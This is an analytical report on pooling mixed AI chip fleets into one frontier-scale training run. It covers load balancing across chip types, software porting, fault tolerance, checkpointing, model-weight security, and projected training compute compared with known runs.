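### Unequal speeds

In synchronous training, each step lasts until the slowest participant finishes. Suppose one site processes 200 million tokens per second, another processes 100 million, and each step uses a batch of 900 million tokens.

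| Division of the batch | Fast site | Slow site | Length of step | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 450 million tokens in 2.25 seconds | 450 million tokens in 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 200 million tokens per second |
| Shares in proportion to speed | 600 million tokens in 3 seconds | 300 million tokens in 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 300 million tokens per second |

With equal shares, the fast site is idle half the time and the slow site doesn't speed up the run, because the fast site could process the whole batch alone in 4.5 seconds. A site less than half as fast would slow the run down. Unequal shares recover the whole loss, provided that the software gives every token the same weight when it combines the gradients. If it averaged the two sites' average gradients, each token at the slow site would count twice as much as one at the fast site.

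Engineers can also use different types of chip as successive stages of a pipeline and give the faster ones more layers. If the fast chips are twice as fast as the slow ones, a 90-layer model would be balanced with 60 layers on the fast chips and 30 on the slow ones. The balance is not always exact, because layers come in whole numbers. With 32 layers, the best split is 21 and 11, which is about 3% slower than a perfect one.

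### Unequal memory and networks

A division of layers that balances speed may not fit in memory. In the 90-layer example, the fast chips need room for twice as many layers as the slow ones. Newer chips from one maker are usually faster and have more memory, but a faster chip from a different maker often doesn't have more memory. According to *MemX* (2026), this mismatch is why the usual method of dividing layers in proportion to speed does not work for mixed-vendor clusters.

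*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 100-billion-parameter model at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on four types of chip, labeled A to D without naming their makers. Chip D has at least 1.5 times the peak rate of an Nvidia A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory, while Chip B is slower than an A100 but has 64 gigabytes. In separate tests on 256 chips of each type, Chip D processed 99.5 tokens per chip per second and Chip B processed 143.7. Chip D lost time moving data to and from the servers' ordinary memory and exchanging results with neighboring chips.

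Some fairly recent chips have too little memory for the reference run. A TPU v6e has 32 gigabytes, so one training copy would need about 43,000 chips. That is about 170 pods of 256 chips, and the heaviest traffic would have to travel between pods at only 100 Gb/s per chip. A consolidator would do better to use v6e chips for rollouts with a smaller model.

Networks can also be poorly matched. An Ironwood pod can hold a full copy of the reference model, but at 100 Gb/s per chip it would need about 2.5 seconds to receive each step's gradient data. The B200s in the earlier example need 0.4 seconds. Ironwood could keep up with steps of 4.8 seconds but not 1.3 seconds.

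### Unequal arithmetic

Two chips can give different answers to the same calculation because they round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Chips normally keep running totals in a more precise format to limit such errors, but makers still choose different orders of addition.

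Formats with the same number of bits can also differ. The largest value in the MI300X's main 8-bit format is 240, compared with 448 on an H100, so numbers scaled for the H100 can be too large for the MI300X. Trainium2 can use either ordinary rounding or stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Chips within a single generation can also differ in speed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists the B300's rate for 8-bit integers as about one-fifteenth of the B200's, although the two chips have the same rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

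Training is already noisy, so small random differences probably do little harm. Tang and colleagues compared each of their chips with an A100 by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. The loss at each step differed by 0.4% to 1.2% on average, within the 1.5% limit they had set. That limit is fairly loose, since in the DiLoCo tests a 1.1% higher loss was equivalent to about 20% less compute. However, these averages don't distinguish higher losses from lower ones, so they don't show that the final model would be worse. A consistent bias would be more dangerous than random differences, and 300 steps are too few to rule one out.

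Anthropic's experience shows how hard such faults are to find. The company aims for the same quality from Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, but in August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A bad configuration on TPU servers corrupted some output. The third bug, in the compiler that turns a model's code into instructions for the TPU, affected one model for almost two weeks.

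Anthropic had already run into a related problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next token. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between them.

The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the mix of user complaints didn't point to a single cause. All three bugs affected the service, not training. A similar fault in a training run could be worse, because it would affect the parameters that every site shares. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked whether using three platforms was worth the slower development. Anthropic has kept using all three platforms, presumably because it could not get enough chips from one maker.

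### The software barrier

Each chipmaker has its own software for programming its chips. The most important parts are kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation efficiently on a particular chip, and a communication library, which carries out exchanges between chips, such as all-reduce.

| Chips | Main software | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CUDA | NCCL |
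| AMD | ROCm | RCCL |
| Google TPU | JAX and the XLA compiler | Generated by XLA |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | Neuron's own library |
| Huawei Ascend | CANN | HCCL |

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch or JAX, which hide many of these differences. JAX runs on both Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a model written in it can move between them without a complete rewrite. But the fastest training code includes custom kernels, which engineers have to write and tune for each chip. Code may need changes even for a new generation from the same maker. For example, software treats each Ironwood TPU as two devices with separate memories, whereas it treated the TPU v5p as one.

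Communication is a harder problem because the makers' libraries are incompatible. Software that supports several makers' chips is usually somewhat slower, as *HetCCL* (2026) explains. The simplest method copies data from one chip into its server's ordinary memory, sends it to another server, and copies it into the other chip. Direct transfers between the chips avoid those copies. Tang and colleagues found that direct transfers were almost ten times faster on average, but part of the gain came from replacing ordinary network software with a faster protocol.

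### How long porting takes

No one has published a full account of moving a frontier training run to another maker's chips, but several cases give an idea of the work involved. Tang and colleagues' software lets researchers use four different chips by adding one line to a PyTorch program, but the developers first had to standardize more than 300 operations. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project, which connected 16 GPUs. Although the two makers' software is similar, the team needed extensive debugging to fix frequent hangs.

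The best performance also requires rare skills. Semafor's *Amazon’s Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic hired engineers who could reverse-engineer Nvidia chips to find the instructions that control them directly. Amazon made that work easier for Trainium2 by agreeing to disclose the chip's instructions. According to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Trainium's existing modes suited expert kernel engineers, and Amazon planned to wait until mid-2026 to support the simpler mode most researchers wanted. Most researchers have little experience outside Nvidia's software. Air Street Press projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions of AI chips in open research papers in 2026.

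Based on this evidence, a skilled team might need one to four weeks to adapt a run to another generation of the same maker's chips, and two to six months to move it from Nvidia to AMD. Moving to TPUs, Trainium or Ascend for the first time would probably take six to twelve months. These estimates are guesses. AI coding agents may shorten the work considerably, but engineers would still need time on the machines to test the results.

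A consolidator can avoid most of this delay by choosing a developer that already uses several makers' chips. Anthropic is the clearest example, and others are following. By Air Street Press's count, 16 of the 26 gigawatts of capacity OpenAI has publicly contracted are for chips from makers other than Nvidia. Much of that capacity has not been built yet, but OpenAI will have to port its software to use it.

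### Mixing inside a learner

Engineers can mix chip types within one copy of the model or give each copy only one type. Mixing within a copy is harder because the chips exchange data many times in every training step. In both published experiments described here, the researchers gave each pipeline stage a single type of chip, so they didn't need an efficient all-reduce among different types.

Hu and colleagues combined eight Nvidia H200s with eight AMD MI325Xs and trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The AMD chip is 32% faster by its specifications but was 3% to 8% slower in practice, so they gave the AMD chips only 15 of 32 layers in one model and 12 of 28 in the other. The mixed system ran at 98.2% and 94.4% of the Nvidia machine's speed, apparently measured per GPU. Both results are within 2% of the average for the two machines working separately, so mixing itself slowed training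 very little. The loss curves also closely matched those from the separate machines over 500 steps. The test's main weakness is that it used only 16 GPUs, too few to learn much about failures and congestion among thousands.

Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about scale. Their main test with all four chip types used 256 of each, or 1,024 chips. The table shows the mixed cluster's speed as a percentage of the combined speed of the separate groups, each training with batches of 2 million tokens.

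| Mixed cluster | Same batch as each separate group | Batch equal to the separate groups' total |
|---|---|---|
| Three types, 768 chips | 90% | 109% |
| Four types, 1,024 chips | 77% | 104% |

Larger batches help by keeping the long pipeline busy. The results above 100% are possible because a shortage of memory had slowed some of the chips when they worked alone. In the mixed cluster, the chips with the most memory took the early stages, which need the most, and the others no longer had to work around the shortage. A fleet of chips that each suit the model well would not see this gain.

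Balancing the work across stages mattered more than the speed of the connections. In a test with two chip types, each step took 26% longer when every stage had the same number of layers, and 10% longer when data passed through the servers' ordinary memory. A search program took about 12 seconds to choose how to divide the layers. Tang and colleagues also tested up to 2,432 chips of two types, but the reference run would use more than 1,000 times as many.

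### Mixing between learners

A consolidator would more often find one type of chip at each site. Each site can then hold complete copies of the model and use the chip maker's own communication library, so only the exchanges between sites have to connect different makers' chips. In synchronous training, those exchanges are still large and frequent. A method such as DiLoCo makes them small enough to pass through CPUs, so the differences between the makers' libraries matter much less.

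Google tested this arrangement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Eight learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with four learners on each of two TPU types. Google calls them v5e and v5p when describing the experiment, but v6e and v5p in the caption to the results. The discrepancy matters for interpreting the test because, according to ML Hyperpolyglot's *Accelerators*, the v5p has 2.3 times the peak 16-bit rate of the v5e but only half that of the v6e.

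In either case, Google gave the learners different numbers of chips to allow for their memory, which left the slowest learner 18% behind the fastest. It then added an artificial 10% variation in speed. The table compares three rules for when the coordinator combines the learners' work.

| Rule | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
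| Proceed as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, but use spare time to include others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

When the coordinator proceeded immediately, the chips stayed busy but the model was badly harmed, because the coordinator usually combined the work of only one learner at a time. The flexible wait prevented nearly all of this harm and still kept the chips busy. Moderate differences in speed therefore seem manageable, although the model was tiny and both chip types use Google's software. The experiment did not test whether learners on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips would train equally well together.

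### Which chips could work together

The table gives rough estimates of how much of each type's nominal H100e would be useful in the reference run. They assume that the developer has already ported its software, and they exclude any loss from infrequent synchronization.

| Chips | Useful share | Best way to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 90–95% | Unequal shares of the batch, with one generation per copy |
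| Google Ironwood | 85–95% | Separate sites or learners |
| Amazon Trainium2 and Trainium3 | 80–90% | Separate learners |
| AMD MI300X and later | 65–80% | Separate learners, or pipeline stages beside Nvidia chips |
| A100, Ascend 910C and older TPUs | 40–50% | Rollouts, or training a smaller model |

The low figure for AMD comes from Hu and colleagues' test, where the AMD chips' speed relative to Nvidia's was only 70% to 74% of what their peak rates imply. The oldest chips have a low share mainly because the usual H100e count uses their 8-bit integer rate. This discount matters most in China, where Ascend chips make up more of the stock.

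Nvidia chips alone might almost be enough for an American run. If 60% of the 24 to 30 million H100e on American soil are Nvidia chips and half of those are at large enough sites, about 7 to 9 million H100e would be available, slightly less than the reference run needs. Half of Google's TPUs would add about 4 million. After the discounts, the combined fleet would be worth about 10 to 12 million H100e, just enough to finish the run in roughly 100 days if most of the TPUs are Ironwoods.

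## Preparing the run and keeping it going

A fleet just large enough to finish the reference run in 100 days leaves no time for a slow start or frequent stops, though both are normal. Developers prepare for months before a record run. In a fleet of millions of chips, something probably breaks about once a minute.

### From handover to full speed

The table gives rough times for a developer that has already ported its software. The steps can overlap, and different sites can go through them at different times.

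| Step | Likely time | Possible before the handover? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the training text and code | 3–12 months | Yes |
| Small and medium trial runs | 3–12 months | Yes, on the developer's own chips |
| Set up accounts, access rules and security at each site | 1–3 weeks | Partly |
| Acceptance tests | 3–14 days | Only if the owner agrees |
| Copy software and text to the site | 1–3 days | No |
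| Trials across several sites | 2–4 weeks | Only on a few sites |
| Grow to the full fleet | 1–3 months | No |

A well-prepared developer could probably have the first sites doing useful work about a month after the handover. One that started preparing only on the day of the handover might leave most of the chips idle for half a year or more.

xAI began training on Colossus 1 only 19 days after the first rack arrived, but the site took longer to reach its full size. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site had about 25,000 H100e on August 11, 2024 and 100,000 on September 2. By February 2025 it had 200,000, and xAI was reporting jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs.

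Machines that have run inference for a year still need acceptance tests. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that training can push hardware hard enough to expose defects that factory tests miss. Finding the worst machines early helps a lot, because a few machines cause much of the trouble. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs, where three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

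Meta tests for faulty hardware by training a small model several times on one server with identical data and settings. The results should match exactly, so any difference points to a hardware fault. A consolidator could run this test on every server at once.

Copying the training text is quick. At four bytes per token, the reference run's text fills 8 petabytes, but each of the 23 sites needs only its own share of about 350 terabytes, which one 400 Gb/s line can carry in two hours. Starting the software can be harder, because thousands of servers reading the same small files can overwhelm shared storage. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, describes how Argonne National Laboratory instead passes copies from server to server, which takes about 13 minutes for 4,096 servers.

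### Why trial runs take so long

The reference run is too expensive to start twice, so the developer first trains a series of smaller models. It plots their losses against the compute they used and extends the curve to the full run. A trial loss well above the curve suggests a fault or a bad setting.

OpenAI's preparation for GPT-4.5 is the best public example. Hamamoto's *Behind GPT-4.5* reports that the project began about two years before the model's release, and that large trial runs began about a year before the main run. The team started from a configuration it knew worked and added changes one by one. The main run still started slowly. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a podcast with the team, quotes a member recalling that the estimated time to completion was once two years and came down as engineers fixed problems.

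More chips would shorten this work only partly, because many trials depend on earlier ones. Larger trials use settings that engineers found in smaller ones. Two changes that each help on their own may do harm when combined, and testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs.

Each trial also takes a minimum amount of time because its steps happen in order. A trial that uses 1% of the reference run's compute, with a model and text each a tenth as large, needs about 530,000 steps at the largest batch size the earlier formula allows. At one second per step, that takes six days.

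Some faults appear only at large scale. On the South Korean cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. At Argonne, models with 2 and 20 billion parameters trained normally, but an 80-billion-parameter model failed within 14 steps with each of three optimizers. Only tests on the full fleet can reveal faults that depend on its size, and the fleet can run only one such test at a time.

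A developer can still do much of this work before it gets the extra chips. With a fleet the size of OpenAI's, it could run a trial of 5×10^26 FLOP in about 17 days on a tenth of its chips. It can also rehearse without AI chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes how Meta tested its control software on ordinary processors, with dummy code in place of the GPUs' calculations. Meta found that checking which copies of the model were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were ready, and the check later took the same time on the real cluster.

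### How often something breaks

If chips fail independently, the average time between failures is simple to calculate:

time between failures in the fleet = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

If each chip failed once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. Real failure rates seem to be lower. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, which is about one every three hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years.

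*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* gives newer figures. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per GPU every 9.5 years if each server has eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, and GPU memory was the most common cause. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. That is nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU, and Meta does not explain the difference.

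| Time between failures of one GPU | Basis | 100,000 GPUs | 1.2 million GPUs | Reference run (3.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Google's assumption | 5 minutes | 26 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 3.4 years | Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 90 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 5.8 years | Llama 3 | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 9.5 years | Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 4 minutes | 81 seconds |

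After a failure, operators usually stop every chip, replace the broken machine and restart from the last saved state. Meta found that this takes up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. Just setting up the connections among them takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would train only 44% of the time. The reference run would make almost no progress this way, because the next failure would nearly always come before the restart finished.

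Healthy chips therefore have to keep training while others recover. Meta tested this on 98,000 H100s holding 12 copies of a model. When engineers shut down one copy, the others stalled for about three minutes before continuing, then stalled for another 100 seconds when that copy returned. Meta calculates that this method would raise useful time to 80%, but that figure seems to rely on two fixes Meta had not yet tested at full scale. With the stalls Meta measured, the same formula gives about 72%.

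### Google's simulations

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting each learner train without waiting for the others. The table shows goodput in simulations from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Elastic training continues on fewer chips after a failure instead of waiting for a replacement.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
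| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 separate learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 separate learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Google assumed one failure per chip per year, which it called aggressive. It also assumed the system could reorganize itself within tens of seconds after a failure, which looks optimistic compared with Meta's experience.

As a rule of thumb, a run split among several learners has about the same goodput as a single learner running on one learner's share of the chips. If 23 learners divided the reference run's 3.7 million GPUs, each would have about 160,000, and goodput would be about 88%. At Llama 3's failure rate, goodput would be in the mid-90s.

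Google trained real models on thousands of chips, simulated a much larger number of chips and their failures, and shrank each batch to match the simulated loss of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with failures simulated for a run on 1.2 million chips scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. This is good evidence that interruptions do little harm to a small model, but much weaker evidence that the software would work on a million real chips.

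### Adding machines partway through

Borrowed chips may arrive late or leave early. Google tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model, using four permanent learners and adding others for half of the training computation. The table shows training time relative to a run with no added machines.

| Added machines | Ordinary elastic training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
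| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Adding a small number of machines slowed ordinary training because every chip had to wait while the new machines received the model. Decoupled DiLoCo avoided this, and the models' scores hardly changed. Its training times almost exactly match what perfect use of the added machines would give, so they were probably simulated rather than measured.

Adding a new learner to the reference run would be harder. It has to copy the parameters and the optimizer's records from another learner, about 430 terabytes if each number takes two bytes. Google's system requires the copy to finish within one synchronization cycle. With a cycle of 30 steps at 4.8 seconds each, that would take a 24 Tb/s link, several times what synchronization needs. Over a 2 Tb/s link, the copy would take about half an hour, and the new learner would start with a much older version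 of the model than Google allows.

Letting each site join the run as soon as it is ready could save more than a month. Suppose a government order delivers 1 million H100e after one month, 5 million after three and 10 million after five, and each site needs another month of preparation. The reference run would finish about eight months after the order if sites join as they become ready, or about nine months after it if the developer waits for the whole fleet.

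### Slow machines and silent errors

Some machines slow down instead of stopping, which is harder to detect. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. In the reference run, that is about 900 steps. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of large jobs had such slowdowns and took about 35% longer on average.

Faulty hardware can also produce a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. It caused six of Llama 3's interruptions, and at the same rate the reference run would have about 25 a day. In Meta's newer job, 37 interruptions came from silent or numerical errors, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

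The size of an error does not reliably predict how much damage it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the effects of some large errors fade, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting harm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose monitoring for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step when one appears. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With separate learners, the coordinator could also reject an abnormal change before it reached the other sites.

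### Saving the model

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training. Each save takes time, but longer gaps between saves mean more work is lost after a failure. At Argonne, saving a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model stops training for about 24 seconds, or about 5 if most of the writing happens in the background. Foreman recommends saving every few tens of minutes when failures occur every few hours. He also warns that unlimited background saving once brought down a job by competing with its training traffic.

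The reference run could not go back to a checkpoint after every failure. Instead, a recovering copy of the model would get its state from a healthy copy, as in Meta's system, and the developer would use checkpoints only for failures that stopped the whole run. Writing a petabyte every hour takes about 280 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the maximum speed of the South Korean cluster's storage. That cluster's saves averaged 16% of the maximum.

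### Power and staff

Chips in synchronous training start and stop together, so their power use can change abruptly. If every site in the 10-gigawatt reference run stalled at once, the effect on the grid would be like several large power plants switching on or off together. Operators can smooth the change with batteries or by giving idle chips dummy work. Smoothing can cause delays, and in Meta's 98,000-GPU test it added 45 seconds to the recovery. Separate learners reduce the problem because they seldom stall at the same time.

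The run would also need many repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many repairs requiring the vendor. If that rate applies to each of the 18 servers in an NVL72 rack, the reference run would need 600 to 1,500 repairs a day. If each technician makes four repairs per shift, the sites would need roughly 250 to 600 technicians in total, allowing for days off. The current operators already employ many of these technicians, which is another reason to leave the operators in charge of their buildings.

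Engineers who can diagnose a failing training run are much scarcer. The project might need 100 to 200 of them, working around the clock, though this is a guess. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect said the GPT-4.5 run was at the edge of what his team could keep up with, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance. Automation helps with routine failures. On the South Korean cluster, median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones.

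Spare machines also shorten repairs. Argonne keeps ten spare servers for a job on 512, and the South Korean cluster kept three for 60. At these ratios, the reference run would need 2% to 5% more chips than it uses.

### Protecting the model on other companies' sites

Every pretraining site holds a full copy of the model, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Some sites would belong to the developer's competitors, whose staff would have physical access to the machines. A government project might also have to vet thousands of technicians and network engineers, which could take longer than moving the customers out.

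The model's size gives some protection against theft, because copying its parameters over a 10 Gb/s connection would take about 32 hours. A site could limit outgoing traffic and raise an alarm if traffic exceeded the limit. Such a limit is harder to apply when the learners routinely send large parts of the model to one another, so the links between sites should be encrypted and carry only that traffic.

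Recent Nvidia GPUs also have a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data to keep a server's owner from reading it. Older chips such as the A100 lack this mode, and engineers would have to test how much using it slows a large training run. A simpler precaution is to keep the newest model off the least trusted sites. Those sites could generate synthetic text with an older model, whose theft would matter less.

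## What the run would yield, and what it would displace

Each obstacle described so far reduces either the number of chips in the run or the work they do, and the losses multiply:

run compute = fleet × share obtained × share connected × peak rate × utilization × goodput × time

The table gives rough assumptions for a 100-day run. The "share connected" is the share of the obtained chips that are at large enough sites and can train together with the rest.

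| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share obtained, one lab (OpenAI) | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Share obtained, one hyperscaler (Google) | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Share obtained, all US-controlled chips | 15% | 33% | 60% |
| Share obtained, the world | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Share connected, one firm | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share connected, US-controlled chips or the world | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Utilization | 20% | 30% | 40% |
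| Goodput | 70% | 90% | 95% |

In the middle case, OpenAI uses its research chips and a few of its inference chips, and Google keeps serving most of its cloud customers. The US government gets the 10 million H100e covered by the emergency order described earlier. In the government's low case, owners and courts block most of that order. The row for the world is hypothetical, since no government can take control of all those chips.

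| Tier | Operating H100e | Low | Middle | High | Time for the reference run, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 6 million | 3×10^27 FLOP | 1.2×10^28 | 2.5×10^28 | 14 months |
| One hyperscaler | 10 million | 3×10^27 | 1.2×10^28 | 3.5×10^28 | 13 months |
| All US-controlled chips | 30 million | 4×10^27 | 2.8×10^28 | 9.5×10^28 | 6 months |
| The world | 40 million | 6×10^27 | 3.4×10^28 | 1.2×10^29 | 5 months |

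In the middle case for US-controlled chips, only 6 million of the 10 million H100e can join the pretraining run, and the run reaches 58% of the reference run's compute in 100 days. If officials ordered chips only from large, well-connected sites, all 10 million could join, and the reference run would take about 103 days. Choosing such sites therefore matters almost as much as getting more chips.

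The low and high cases assume that everything goes badly or well at once, so the likely range is narrower. The table leaves out the months of preparation and any loss of quality from infrequent synchronization, which might waste up to 45% of the compute.

In the middle case, pooling all US-controlled chips would allow a training run only 2.4 times as large as OpenAI could do alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. If that growth continues, OpenAI could match the pooled run in less than eight months.

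### How large actual runs are

All these figures are far above the size of known training runs.

| Run | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 FLOP | Estimate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Company disclosure |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | Perhaps 3×10^26 | Outside guess |
| Grok 3 | 4×10^26 | Estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | Estimate |
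| Anthropic's next larger pretraining run | Perhaps 1.5×10^27 | Outside guess |
| All US-controlled chips, middle case | 2.8×10^28 | Calculation above |

The disclosure comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the models under 10^26 FLOP include some that set new performance records. The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, points out in a reply there that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. The two outside guesses in the table are his.

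The estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which has only limited data on closed models since early 2025. There seem to be no good public estimates for OpenAI's and Google's latest models, and Grok 4 may no longer be the largest run. As far as outsiders can tell, the middle case for US-controlled chips is about 56 times the largest run so far and at least 280 times a typical Claude model.

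### Why developers do not train on everything they have

OpenAI could probably do a training run with more than 20 times the compute of the largest known run, on chips it already uses. Developers have several reasons not to attempt a run that large.

AI developers need most of their research chips to find out what to train. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 shows the risk. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

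A bigger model also takes more computation to run. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. The reference model has 4 trillion, so each token would take about nine times as much arithmetic. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers has good reason to prefer a smaller model.

Reinforcement learning has also offered a better return recently. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's disclosures, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its later model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

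### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho published the best-known forecast of a consolidated run in July 2025. They estimated that an American national project could complete a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4 and 500 times the size of Grok 3, the largest run when they published.

They reached this figure in two ways. First, they assumed the government would spend the same share of national income as at the peak of the Apollo program, or $244 billion a year for three years. If 80% of that money went to hardware and chips improved by 30% a year, a 100-day run at 40% utilization would come to 1.2×10^29 FLOP.

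Second, they projected Nvidia's American sales and got 27 million H100e, which they said would deliver about 3×10^29 FLOP. The supply formula gives only 1.9×10^29 FLOP for that many chips at 40% utilization, and that figure is closer to their headline figure.

Nearly all of this growth comes from new purchases. Berg and Ho think the four- to fivefold gain from consolidation alone equals about a year of normal growth.

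Private companies have since done most of the buying. The biggest American technology companies' spending for 2026 is more than twice the Apollo-sized budget, and US-controlled chips passed 27 million H100e about a year earlier than forecast. The chip comparison is slightly unfair to Berg and Ho, whose count covers only Nvidia chips.

Their power estimate is too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which planned gas plants could supply. But they reduced the chips' power in proportion to utilization, and chips at 40% utilization draw much more than 40% of their maximum power. At Blackwell chips' power per H100e, the same fleet needs more than 20 gigawatts, so putting it all on one site would be far harder than they suggest.

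Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of new chips. Consolidation would then be more useful, because existing chips would be almost the only ones available.

### How many years of growth this is worth

A one-time gain can be converted into years of ordinary growth:

years gained = log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

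Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year on average. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals 1.9 years of growth. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it equals 2.4 years.

The size of the largest training run has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than the stock of AI compute has grown. At that rate, a tenfold gain puts a run only 1.4 years ahead of the trend. If run sizes had followed the trend since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest would now be about 5×10^27 FLOP. In the middle case, a run on US-controlled chips would be about six times that size, or 13 months ahead.

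Some of this lead would disappear before the run finished. If getting the chips, preparing them and training took eight months, the trend would have reached about 1.4×10^28 FLOP by then, and the consolidated run would be five months ahead of it. The lead would be larger if developers continued to use much less compute for their runs than their fleets allow, as Anthropic seems to have done.

### From compute to capability

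Loss has a floor above zero because some text is unpredictable. The part above this floor is the reducible loss. A common estimate is that reducible loss falls as compute^(−1/6), so ten times the compute cuts it by about 32%. The exponent comes from much smaller runs, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Increase in compute | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 1/6 | Exponent 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
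| 2.4 times (one lab to all US-controlled chips) | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| 10 times | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| 56 times (Grok 4 to all US-controlled chips) | 33% | 49% | 55% |
| 280 times (10^26 FLOP to all US-controlled chips) | 43% | 61% | 68% |

These calculations assume that the developer has enough good data, which is doubtful. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The reference run needs 2,000 trillion tokens. The developer could repeat its text a few times, add private data, images and video, or generate synthetic text.

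It could also train a larger model on less text. At the usual 20 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would train a model with 20 trillion active parameters on 400 trillion tokens. Enough text might exist for that run, but the model would take five times as much compute to use.

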